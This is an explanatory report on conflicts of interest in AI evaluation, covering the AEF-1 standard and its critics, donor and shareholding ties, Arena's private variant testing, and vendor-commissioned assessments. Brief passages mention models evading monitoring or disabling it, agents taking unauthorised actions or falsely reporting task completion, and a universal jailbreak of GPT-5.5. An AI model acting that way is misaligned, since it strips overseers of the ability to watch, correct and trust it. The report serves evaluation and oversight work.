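AEF-1 is the closest thing AI evaluators have to a shared rule on ties. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum. The standard's most detailed critic, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, quotes its most relevant clauses in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

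Condition 2.2 is that the company providing the AI system "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Condition 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict of interest policy and follow it. Condition 2.4 requires them to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. More specific items cover equity stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator, and anyone who works on the evaluation while also working for the provider or a direct competitor. The evaluator records its answers in a checklist.

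Only condition 2.2 prohibits an arrangement. Conditions 2.3 and 2.4 require disclosure, so an evaluator can have several serious conflicts and still comply if it lists them all. This is defensible for a minimum standard in a young field, but meeting AEF-1 does not show that an evaluator is free of conflicts.

Transluce wrote its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to satisfy condition 2.3, and the policy is one example of how to comply. Nobody may evaluate a developer's systems while working for that developer or holding a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, partner or dependant. Transluce may charge developers for evaluations, though it had not done so by November 2026, and it must disclose any paid evaluations. It also reports how much of its income comes from developers and their employees. In 2025 it received nothing from the companies themselves, but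 32 percent of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.

That figure is far more useful than a list of donors, and it is also a lot of money from people with a stake in the companies. But the policy counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when the money arrived. The published figure would miss someone who resigned the day before donating, even if they still owned millions of dollars in shares.

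In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum asked for stricter terms for embedded evaluators, in an open letter that more than 100 people had signed at publication. Under its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), frontier AI companies should not own or govern such an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator should take no reward that depends on its findings. Because Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools, it would find it hard to meet the condition on other business unless its evaluation practice counted as a separate organisation.

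AEF-1 and the letter are voluntary, though legislation is slowly starting to support the same aims. Kalkar and colleagues report that a California law passed in September 2026 lets organisations apply for official designation as independent verifiers if they can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. No developer has to hire one. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has pointed out that even independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

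### METR's policy and the outsider test

METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The same rule would have cost Transluce 38 percent of its 2025 revenue. Apollo Research charges vendors and argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries. METR refuses fees, so it depends on donors.

METR is less strict about in-kind support. It describes the free tokens it receives from companies as "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. These uses should be assessed separately, because a vendor that gives a rater access to test its model is supplying the thing being tested, while tokens spent on unrelated work save the rater money it would otherwise have to raise.

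Suppose Lanternlist receives $300,000 of free tokens a year and needs $50,000 of them to test the vendor's products. The other $250,000 works much like a donation. Lanternlist could pay the list price for those tokens, or it could publish the figure and let readers judge. METR discloses that it takes free tokens, but to weigh the tie, readers also need to know roughly what the tokens are worth.

METR has a test for individual staff conflicts that doesn't depend on a list. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person contributed to the assessment. They then imagine publishing the account in full and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose any remaining ones in its reports.

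The test can catch ties that nobody thought to put on a form, such as a close friendship or an old grudge. Its weakness is that METR's own staff answer for the imaginary outsider. According to Moore and colleagues, most conflicted auditors sincerely believe they are fair, and people who believe this will tend to imagine an outsider who agrees with them. A simple improvement would be to show the written account to a few real outsiders, with names removed where necessary, and ask whether they would trust the assessment less. If two out of five said yes, the rater would have learned of a concern its staff might have missed.

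### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman's first essay criticising the Forum, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), published in November, traced links between the Forum's twelve member organisations, AI companies and charities connected with effective altruism. In Bak-Coleman's view, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all of them. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. The second essay, dated December 3, criticises that document.

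It opens with an invented example in which a brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating his sister's company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

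The easiest gap to confirm is that the checklist has no look-back period, a span of time before the work during which past ties still count. Its employment question covers only jobs held during the evaluation, so a person who left the vendor last month can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Bak-Coleman found that one contributor to a METR report assessing OpenAI had recently left the company, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its system card for GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model. That is more serious than an old job in another department, because the researcher had advised on the product under review.

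AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could still cover such cases. It seems to have covered an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company, since Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures. But under a general duty, each evaluator decides what is relevant. A question about a set period, such as "Have you worked for or advised this company or a competitor in the past 48 months?", gives evaluators less freedom to choose an answer that suits them.

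Bak-Coleman is also right about the wording on competitors. Condition 2.2 covers control by the company whose system is being evaluated, so Google could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaching it, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake. The Forum's September letter partly closes this gap for embedded evaluators, because it objects to ownership or governance by frontier AI companies in general. It would make sense to bring AEF-1 into line with the letter.

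AEF-1 covers shares held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant. It has no specific question about siblings, parents, adult children or close friends. A rater can't reasonably ask its staff to find out what every relative owns, but it could ask them to report any interests held by relatives or close friends that they already know about. That would cover the brother in the example.

Donors' holdings are harder to deal with. A foundation may have no formal link to an AI company and still get its money from someone who owns a large part of one. Transluce's policy would not count a gift from such a foundation as coming from a developer or its employees. Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles or that former employees have sold theirs, and answers that the structure matters more than any one person's intentions. Bak-Coleman asks how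 people would feel if charities funded by investors in BP and Shell had set up the organisations that judged those companies.

The comparison raises a fair question about public trust, but it is much weaker as evidence of bias, because neither essay compares the grades of evaluators with and without such donors. It is also unclear which way the money would bias a rating. A donor who owns Anthropic shares and worries about AI catastrophe might want a harsh report about OpenAI, a harsh report about everyone, or an accurate one. A rater should at least ask its largest donors whether they hold major stakes in AI companies, and publish the answers. It often won't know what smaller donors hold, and it should say so.

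### Future access as a tie

Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' need for future access. Every evaluator that needs a vendor's permission to test next year's model has a reason to judge this year's leniently. Disclosure adds little when the conflict applies to the whole field. Recusal is impossible, and if evaluators refused the work, nobody outside the company would test the model.

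The contract is a better place to fix the problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who controls the resources needed for evaluation, recommends written, multi-year access terms that cover duration and renewal. An evaluator with a three-year agreement can publish a critical report in the first year and still have access to the models in the second. The study applied this standard to Kenya's part in a joint testing exercise and found no public record of how long access would last or how Kenya could renew it.

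The pressure returns as renewal approaches. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators, mainly to stop them from growing too familiar with the company. Rotation could also reduce an evaluator's incentive to protect its future access. If an evaluator knows that its term will end after three years whatever it reports, a lenient final report can't extend the term. It might still hope to return later, or to win work from another vendor that values a lenient evaluator.

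In its letter, the Forum asks for protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. This would protect an evaluator's income but not its access. A contract could also limit how a vendor ends access early, for example by requiring written reasons and a notice period that runs past publication. The vendor could still remove an evaluator who leaked secrets, but would find it harder to end access in retaliation and cite a scheduling problem.

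### Would strict rules leave enough experts?

People who defend looser rules usually point to the shortage of experts who have never worked for a leading lab. A long exclusion period would also waste much of what former employees know, because AI develops so fast that their knowledge of a lab's systems may be out of date after four years.

The shortage of experts is a good argument against exclusion, but it doesn't address the objection about look-back periods. The *PNAS* rule requires authors to declare recent interests, and declaring an old job doesn't remove anyone from the work. AEF-1 could therefore add a question covering the past 48 months without losing any experts. The shortage matters more for shares and job talks, where disclosure alone is a weak remedy.

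Staff shareholdings are hard to handle because there are so few leading AI companies. Suppose a former Anthropic engineer works for a rater and still owns a large block of Anthropic stock. A rule like Transluce's would bar the engineer from evaluations of Anthropic, but not automatically from evaluations of OpenAI, even though bad news about OpenAI could raise the value of Anthropic's shares. If the rater also excluded the engineer from work on competitors, there might be little left for them to do.

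Selling the shares is the cleanest solution, but former employees of private companies often hold stock they cannot yet sell. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should help its former staff, though newly listed companies commonly bar insiders from selling for some months.

A rule from medicine offers a workable compromise for people who can't sell their shares. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant to their guidelines. As Bak-Coleman describes the rule, a panellist with such a tie may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI rater could similarly let the engineer explain how training runs work and suggest tests, while colleagues without shares choose the final tests, score the results and set the grade. The engineer could still influence those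 colleagues, so the report should describe the engineer's role.

Job discussions with the vendor need a firmer rule, because the employee controls them. An analyst who wants to work for the vendor can wait until the report is out or leave the evaluation. The rater may lose someone mid-project, but it can reduce that risk by asking staff before the work starts to agree not to discuss jobs with the vendor until some months after publication.

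### Raters partly owned by a competitor

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, may have an awkward ownership tie. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, one of OpenAI's main competitors owns part of a company that assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

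Condition 2.2 of AEF-1 would allow the arrangement, and condition 2.4 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake. Whether disclosure is enough depends on facts that a rater should record at the start. A holding of 1 or 2 percent with no board seat gives an investor little influence. A large holding with a board seat would be more concerning, and so would a right to see Goodfire's confidential information, because OpenAI's secrets might then reach Anthropic. OpenAI has its own reasons to check for such a right. Readers of a harsh assessment would still want to know about the stake, and so would readers of a gentle one, since Goodfire might be too lenient with OpenAI to avoid looking like Anthropic's agent.

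Recusing an employee can't solve this, because the company itself has the tie. Goodfire could promise in writing that no investor will see its findings before publication. OpenAI could have an assessor with no ties to Anthropic repeat the most important tests. If Anthropic turned out to have real control, Goodfire should refuse the work.

Scale AI is a harder case because Meta's stake in it is so large. Scale sells training data to AI developers and also runs leaderboards that rank their models. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, it announced that model builders of any size could have it test their models, using methods developed with the US AI Safety Institute, and choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale had already been chosen as an official tester when Meta agreed in June 2025 to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company,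 and Scale's chief executive left to lead AI work at Meta.

Meta's shares in Scale came without votes, so Scale could argue that Meta doesn't control it. Few outsiders would find that reassuring when Meta's models compete on Scale's leaderboard. Scale's staff know that Meta owns nearly half the company, and that could influence their scoring even without instructions from Meta. Leaving Meta's models off the leaderboard would solve only part of the problem, because Meta also gains when its competitors rank poorly. Scale could keep designing the tests and let an organisation without such an owner run them and publish the rankings. If Scale kept doing everything itself, it should at least disclose Meta's stake beside the rankings.

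A check made when the institute picked Scale would not have found a 49 percent owner, because that investment came later. A rater's contracts should therefore require it to report any new large investor, and should give its partners the right to withdraw.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Many of these answers rely on disclosure, and experiments give some reason to doubt how well it works. In a 2005 study by Daylain Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants guessed the value of coins in a jar. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely and suggest a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the guessers learned of this conflict in only some of the trials.

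Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $24. The guessers discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were worse than when the conflict was hidden.

The researchers offered two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it in advance. Disclosure may also make advisers feel entitled to exaggerate because the listener has been warned.

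In later experiments, reported in 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can make people trust advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it would suggest that they think the adviser is corrupt. The pressure weakened when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. This should be a smaller problem for AI ratings, since a school district that reads a grade online need not worry about offending the rater. But a parent who learns that a rater gets free tokens from a chatbot's maker still has no way of knowing how far to discount the grade, such as whether to treat a B as a B minus or a D.

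Sah and Loewenstein found a more encouraging effect in 2014. When advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, the prospect of disclosing it led more of them to avoid it. All these experiments were short, and professional raters with careers to protect may behave differently. But the result suggests that disclosure works better as a deterrent than as a warning to readers. To deter conflicts, a rater has to tell its staff, owners and donors what it will publish while they can still sell shares, end job talks or turn down money.

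## Deciding which products appear, and keeping placement unpaid

After dealing with its own ties, a rater has to choose which products to test and how to present the results. Vendors care about these choices because many readers look only at the top of a list. Brightmoor's "featured" box could put its chatbot above competitors with better grades, and Lanternlist could still truthfully say it had never sold a grade.

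### What a vendor can buy

A promise that nobody can pay for placement may cover less than it seems to, because a vendor might want any of six advantages.

| Advantage | How a vendor might get it | Does a rule against paid placement usually cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A listing or onboarding fee | Yes, but perhaps not a fee for faster inclusion |
| Rank | A flat fee or a price per click | Yes |
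| Prominence | A featured box, a logo or a longer profile | Often not, if the rater calls it advertising |
| Early or repeated testing | A testing contract, or early access to a model in return | Rarely |
| Removal of a poor result | A payment, or a right to withdraw | Payment yes, free withdrawal rarely |
| Right to advertise the grade | A licence fee for a badge | Rarely |

Some of these sales do little harm. A clearly labelled advertisement beside a ranking misleads few people if it doesn't affect the ranking. Repeated testing and withdrawal are more serious because they change the published result even though no one pays for rank. A vendor that privately tests five versions of a chatbot and publishes the best score will tend to rank higher than an equally good competitor that had one attempt.

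### LendEDU's sold rankings

LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, told consumers its information was "objective," "accurate," and "unbiased." In early 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company sold its rankings to the highest bidder. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, emails between LendEDU's staff and advertisers showed that an advertiser's position depended on how much it paid per click.

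The FTC also alleged that the company had faked praise for its own site. Of 126 reviews on Trustpilot, 90 percent came from employees, their relatives and friends, or other associates, and all of those gave five stars.

LendEDU and its three operators settled for $350,000. The FTC announced a final order that bars them from misrepresenting the objectivity of rankings, the influence of payment on content, or their connections with companies. The order does not prohibit them from taking payment.

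A trial court treated Gartner's claim to be independent and objective as puffery, while the FTC treated similar words from LendEDU as deception. One difference is that the FTC had emails linking rank to price, whereas NetScout's expert could not show that vendors' spending raised their Gartner ratings. But LendEDU settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right.

### US and EU rules on paid rankings

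The FTC brought the case under the Federal Trade Commission Act's general ban on deceptive practices, according to deceptive.design. Its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, now address paid rankings directly, with the example of a website that ranks headphones and takes money from manufacturers for higher positions. Such rankings are deceptive even if the site never claims to be objective, and the manufacturer that pays may also be liable. A notice that the site receives payments from manufacturers would not be enough, because the payments determine the order. A site that earns referral commissions but does not sell rank must disclose the commissions clearly.

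The guides explain how the FTC interprets the Act but are not binding law. A separate FTC rule on reviews, in force since October 2024, is binding and allows civil penalties for knowing violations. It prohibits a business from presenting a review site it controls as independent when the site covers the business's own products. The rule could apply to a security firm that graded AI filters, including its own, under a neutral-sounding name.

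The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires traders who show consumers search results to clearly disclose advertisements and payments for a higher ranking. Legislators added this rule in 2019, and it has applied since May 2022. Services that let consumers search for products from different sellers must also explain the main factors that determine the order of results.

The search rule fits a comparison site with a search box better than it fits a fixed table of grades. A fixed table could still break the directive's broader rules against misleading omissions and undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content. The directive protects consumers, so it largely doesn't cover ratings written for corporate security teams.

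Both systems deal most clearly with a vendor that pays for a higher position, but a vendor that gets 27 test attempts while a competitor gets one may not have paid for anything.

### Private testing on Arena

The best-documented example of unequal testing comes from Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. Its main rankings measure user preference rather than safety, and people may prefer a model that flatters them or answers a question it should have refused. But a safety rating that let vendors test in the same unequal way would have the same weakness.

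Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. A model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53 percent of the decisive votes between them. Because so many models have similar scores, even a small gain can move a model up several places.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected battles from Arena between January and March 2025 to identify unreleased models that appeared under code names. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including Arena's vision leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none that they could find.

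Meta then published one model, which took second place. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. A reader who downloaded the ordinary Llama 4 Maverick would have got a different model from the one that earned the score.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of extra entries. They entered two identical copies of a model under different names, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them.

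Private tests give vendors data as well as scores, because a vendor that runs its own model sees the prompts users send it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of all test prompts and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. On one day, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of battles, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3 percent.

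That data may help a vendor train for the test. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture that was 70 percent Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than they expected. Cohere would gain from rules that helped smaller vendors, which is a reason to check the findings but not to dismiss them.

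### Arena's reply

Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said any provider could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and large labs submitted more because they developed more models. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly in a future version that vendors could test several variants, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear.

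Arena and the paper disagree less about the data than it seems. Arena disputed an estimate that open models had under 9 percent of the data, saying the true share was 40.9 percent. The paper's figure of 8.9 percent covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7 percent for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's number. Arena also said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. That is a reasonable product decision, but it gives the leading developers more data.

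Arena's criticism of the training experiment is stronger. ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so doubling a win rate there does not show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

Arena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was only noise. This is correct, but it does not answer the main complaint. A vendor that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise by keeping the lucky result and discarding the others.

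### The gain from publishing the best score

This benefit is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a vendor tests n equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

With two versions, the higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average has no bias, so the expected gain is half the expected gap. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. So:

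expected gain for two versions = ½ × √2 × σ × √(2/π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

For larger numbers, the chance that all n errors fall below x standard deviations is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that one does. The expected value of the highest error follows from that:

expected gain = σ × ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the normal density, and the integral runs over all values of x. A computer can evaluate it for any n.

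The table below applies the result to Arena and Lanternlist. The margins of error on the identical copies were about 21 points either way, so σ was about 11 points if those were the usual 95 percent intervals. For Lanternlist, the last column assumes that each attempt uses 400 fresh prompts and that Brightmoor's chatbot has a true failure rate of 10 percent, which deserves a C because a B requires a rate under 8 percent.

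| Attempts | Expected gain in standard deviations | Expected gain on Arena if σ is 11 points | Chance that Brightmoor's C chatbot gets at least one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 14% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 32% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 54% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 88% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 98% |

With 27 attempts, Brightmoor would very likely get a B for a chatbot that deserves a C, even if Lanternlist scored every prompt correctly. Going from one attempt to five raises the expected score by more points than going from five to 27.

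Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena pointed out that such results depend on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If it calculated this in a similar way, its figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the two sides may disagree mainly about how noisy the scores are.

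Real variants usually differ in quality, so the highest score often belongs to a better model. Suppose true quality varies among 27 variants with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the noise in their scores has the same standard deviation. The best observed score would be about 28 points above average, half from real quality and half from luck. Arena is therefore right that private testing helps vendors find their best models, but some of the published gain is still due to luck.

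Errors may also be related, for example if an unusual group of voters judges all the variants in the same week. The gain is then smaller, because luck shared by every variant does not help a vendor choose between them. It is smaller still if the vendor chooses a model for cost or speed rather than for its score.

A vendor that studies the results of its first five variants can adapt the sixth to the voters or prompts, and unlike a lucky score, this advantage does not average out.

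Fresh tests remove the luck only if the rater counts their results alone. If a model was selected based on 2,000 votes and then receives 2,000 more, pooling all the votes only reduces a 22-point lucky gain to about 11 points.

### What Arena has changed

Arena has adopted some of the paper's five recommendations. It now publicly lists retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, compared with 47 that Arena had officially retired. Arena has also changed how often models appear. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published that September, higher-scoring models were more likely to be shown. By April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described public models as typically having an equal chance of selection, with adjustments such as showing new or leading models more often.

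The latest version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has several sensible rules to prevent another Llama 4 episode. A vendor that wants a score before public launch must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. It must also make the model generally available within two weeks and keep it accessible for at least 30 days. If the vendor breaks these conditions, Arena removes the model until Arena can retest it.

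Arena also marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. It originally promised this only for vendors that tested more than 10 models in parallel. The new rule covers more models but is less exact, because it requires "enough" votes instead of the promised 2,000. The policy also leaves unclear whether the old votes stay in the final score. Arena can leave them out, since in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast that month, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

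The main gap remains, because vendors can still test multiple private variants "subject to our system's constraints", with no published limit, and Arena shares the results only with the vendor. Vendors can also withdraw an unreleased model before its test ends, whereas nobody can pause or stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Singh and colleagues wanted every private score published and suggested a maximum of three variants at a time. The preliminary label warns careful readers, but a model gets most of its publicity at launch, when its score still includes the selected votes.

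### How Arena earns its money

Arena was an academic project when many of these practices began. In September 2025 it started selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, and in January LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which it ranks, among the companies it worked with. Its annualised revenue, the current rate of sales projected over a full year, passed $30 million in December 2025. Angelopoulos announced in *$100M in eight months* that it had reached $100 million by June 2026. UA.News reported in *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation* that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October.

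Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, describes the public leaderboard as a charity. According to Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, models "can't pay to get on, can't pay to get off", and scores reflect real votes. If Arena keeps this promise, vendors cannot buy inclusion, rank or removal. The promise does not cover free withdrawal or the number of private attempts each vendor gets.

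Money could most easily affect which models get tested when Arena's capacity is limited. If two vendors want to test 10 variants each and Arena has room for 12, it has to decide which ones wait. Its public policy doesn't specify how it decides or whether paying customers have priority. Arena also has a commercial reason to be generous with testing in general, since its growth depends on how actively labs test and release models, according to the research firm Sacra. None of this shows that customers get better scores. Arena could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many private tests each vendor ran and whether that vendor was a customer.

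On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which checks whether AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things to the wrong source or falsely say they have finished a task. Arena says it compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions, and the highest scorers included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Those models may have behaved best, but if vendors can test several private variants in those sessions and release the one with the best score, the safety ranking has the same problem as the preference ranking.

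### Placement rules at other raters

Design Arena, another site that ranks AI models by votes, has a similar business. According to Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest*, its main customers are the labs whose models it ranks, which buy model onboarding, analytics and licensed data. Sacra argues that the business works only if these services stay separate from how the site assigns prompts, collects votes and calculates scores. Onboarding needs the most care, because if the fee decides whether or when a model appears, the lab is paying for placement even if every vote is genuine.

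RiskRubric lets its partner firms score their own products as long as they disclose it. Disclosure is weaker than a ban because the firm still gains from a good score. RiskRubric's requirement to keep raw results for audit could help reveal repeated testing. If a partner scanned a model six times and submitted the best result, an auditor could find the other five, provided the rule covers discarded scans. Arena releases some of its voting data and its scoring code, so outsiders can check the calculations but not the private results that Arena withholds.

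| Rater | What vendors can pay for | Published limit | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Private evaluations | No payment to join or leave the public leaderboard | No fixed limit on private variants, and vendors can withdraw them |
| Design Arena | Onboarding, analytics and data, according to Sacra | Sacra describes a need for separation, not a rule | Onboarding fees could affect inclusion or timing |
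| RiskRubric | Other services from the partner firms that run the tests | Partners disclose when they score their own or an affiliate's product | No listed duty to disclose customers |

### Rules that would close the gaps

A rater should decide which products qualify before it sees any results, using criteria that vendors can't meet by paying it. Lanternlist could test every homework chatbot that at least 50 school districts use on March 1. If it could afford only 20 tests, it could test the 20 most widely used products or choose 20 at random. It should also list the qualifying products it didn't test and say why, because otherwise a vendor could avoid a bad grade by persuading the rater to wait for the next edition.

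A fast-track fee needs the same caution. Vendors often want a grade before the school buying season, so paying to skip a six-week wait could be worth more to them than a featured box. Fixed test dates would remove that advantage.

Every vendor should get the same number of attempts that can count towards the grade, preferably one. Arena's point that large labs have more models is reasonable, but each released model could have its own single attempt. Vendors could still test drafts privately, as long as the rater then graded the final product from scratch on different prompts. This would stop vendors from gaining by selecting a lucky score. They could still learn what the rater looks for, so the rater should also publish how many private tests each vendor ran.

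Retests after a correction should count too. If Brightmoor fixes its chatbot and gets a B on the second attempt, readers should see both grades and their dates so they can judge whether the product improved or the vendor kept trying until it got lucky.

The rater and vendor should agree before a test begins that the rater will publish the result, whatever it is. For an unreleased model, the rater could hold the score until launch, then publish it with the scores of any variants the vendor dropped. Vendors will dislike this, and some may stop submitting early versions, which would make it harder for the rater to find dangerous behaviour before release. If a vendor refuses these terms, the rater could still test the early version privately, but it should keep that test out of the public ranking.

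**Published licence fees.** A badge that says "Rated B for safety" is valuable in advertising, so a rater may want to charge vendors to use it. Vendors won't pay to advertise a D, so the rater's income depends on how many good grades it gives. Suppose Lanternlist charges $15,000 a year for a badge and half the vendors with a B or better buy one. If it raised the failure limit for a B from 8 to 10 percent and 12 more products qualified, it could expect six more sales, worth $90,000 a year. A badge fee is therefore close to a fee that depends on the result of an evaluation, which Apollo Research refuses to accept.

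A rater can best avoid a conflict of interest by letting any vendor quote its grade for free, with the date, the exact product version and a link to the full report. A rater that needs income from badges should charge every vendor the same published price, disclose the total it earns from them, and set the grade cutoffs before testing starts. It should also withdraw a badge when the product changes enough to need a new test, even if the vendor has paid for the rest of the year.

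## Accepting assessments that vendors commission

A vendor that can't buy a better place in a ranking can still commission an evaluation. A rater could avoid this conflict of interest by refusing all such work, but then nobody outside the company would study risks that appear only in its internal systems. METR (2026) wrote in its June assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that if a later model misbehaved much less, it might be safer or it might have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR said ordinary testing before release could not determine which, because that would require deep access to the company's systems.

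In practice, a rater usually has to decide which terms to accept. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, so by then it should settle who picks the evaluator, who sets the questions, what access the evaluator gets, who pays and when, and who owns the results.

### How honest terms can tilt a finding

A vendor that picks its evaluator can get a lenient assessment even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five competent raters would each test Brightmoor's chatbot honestly, but with different prompts and scoring rules. Their results would average a failure rate of 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If Brightmoor can tell from past reports which rater is the most generous, it can expect a result about 1.16 standard deviations below the average, or 7.7 percent, which would earn the chatbot a B when it deserves a C. Assigning evaluators at random would remove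 this advantage. A vendor that approves each member of the evaluator's team has a similar but smaller advantage.

The choice of questions can matter even more. Suppose a newer Brightmoor chatbot fails 5 percent of typed prompts and 20 percent of spoken ones, and students speak to it 30 percent of the time.

Failure rate in typed chat only: 5 percent (a B)

Failure rate across actual use: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5 percent (a C)

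Both figures are correct. A report on typed chat misleads readers only if they take it for a report on the whole chatbot, and a vendor's press release may encourage that reading.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, describes a narrower type of assessment still, called confirmation, in a technical report (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). The assessor checks how the developer ran its own tests and whether the conclusions follow from them. Assessors who test robustness apply independent methods instead. The report presents outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal safety work, and leaves developers to engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to be informative. Confirmation is useful and cheap, but an assessor asked only to confirm Brightmoor's typed tests could approve every one of them without hearing the voice mode.

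Access limits what an evaluator can find. If a model tries to disable its monitoring in 3 of every 1,000 runs, an evaluator who can examine 400 runs has a 30 percent chance of seeing no attempts (0.997⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30). With 2,000 runs, the chance falls to about one in 400. An evaluator who finds nothing in 400 runs should therefore add that the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because "We found no sabotage" sounds much more reassuring without that figure.

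The version tested also matters. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked. A contract can prevent this by giving the evaluator the right to retest the released version.

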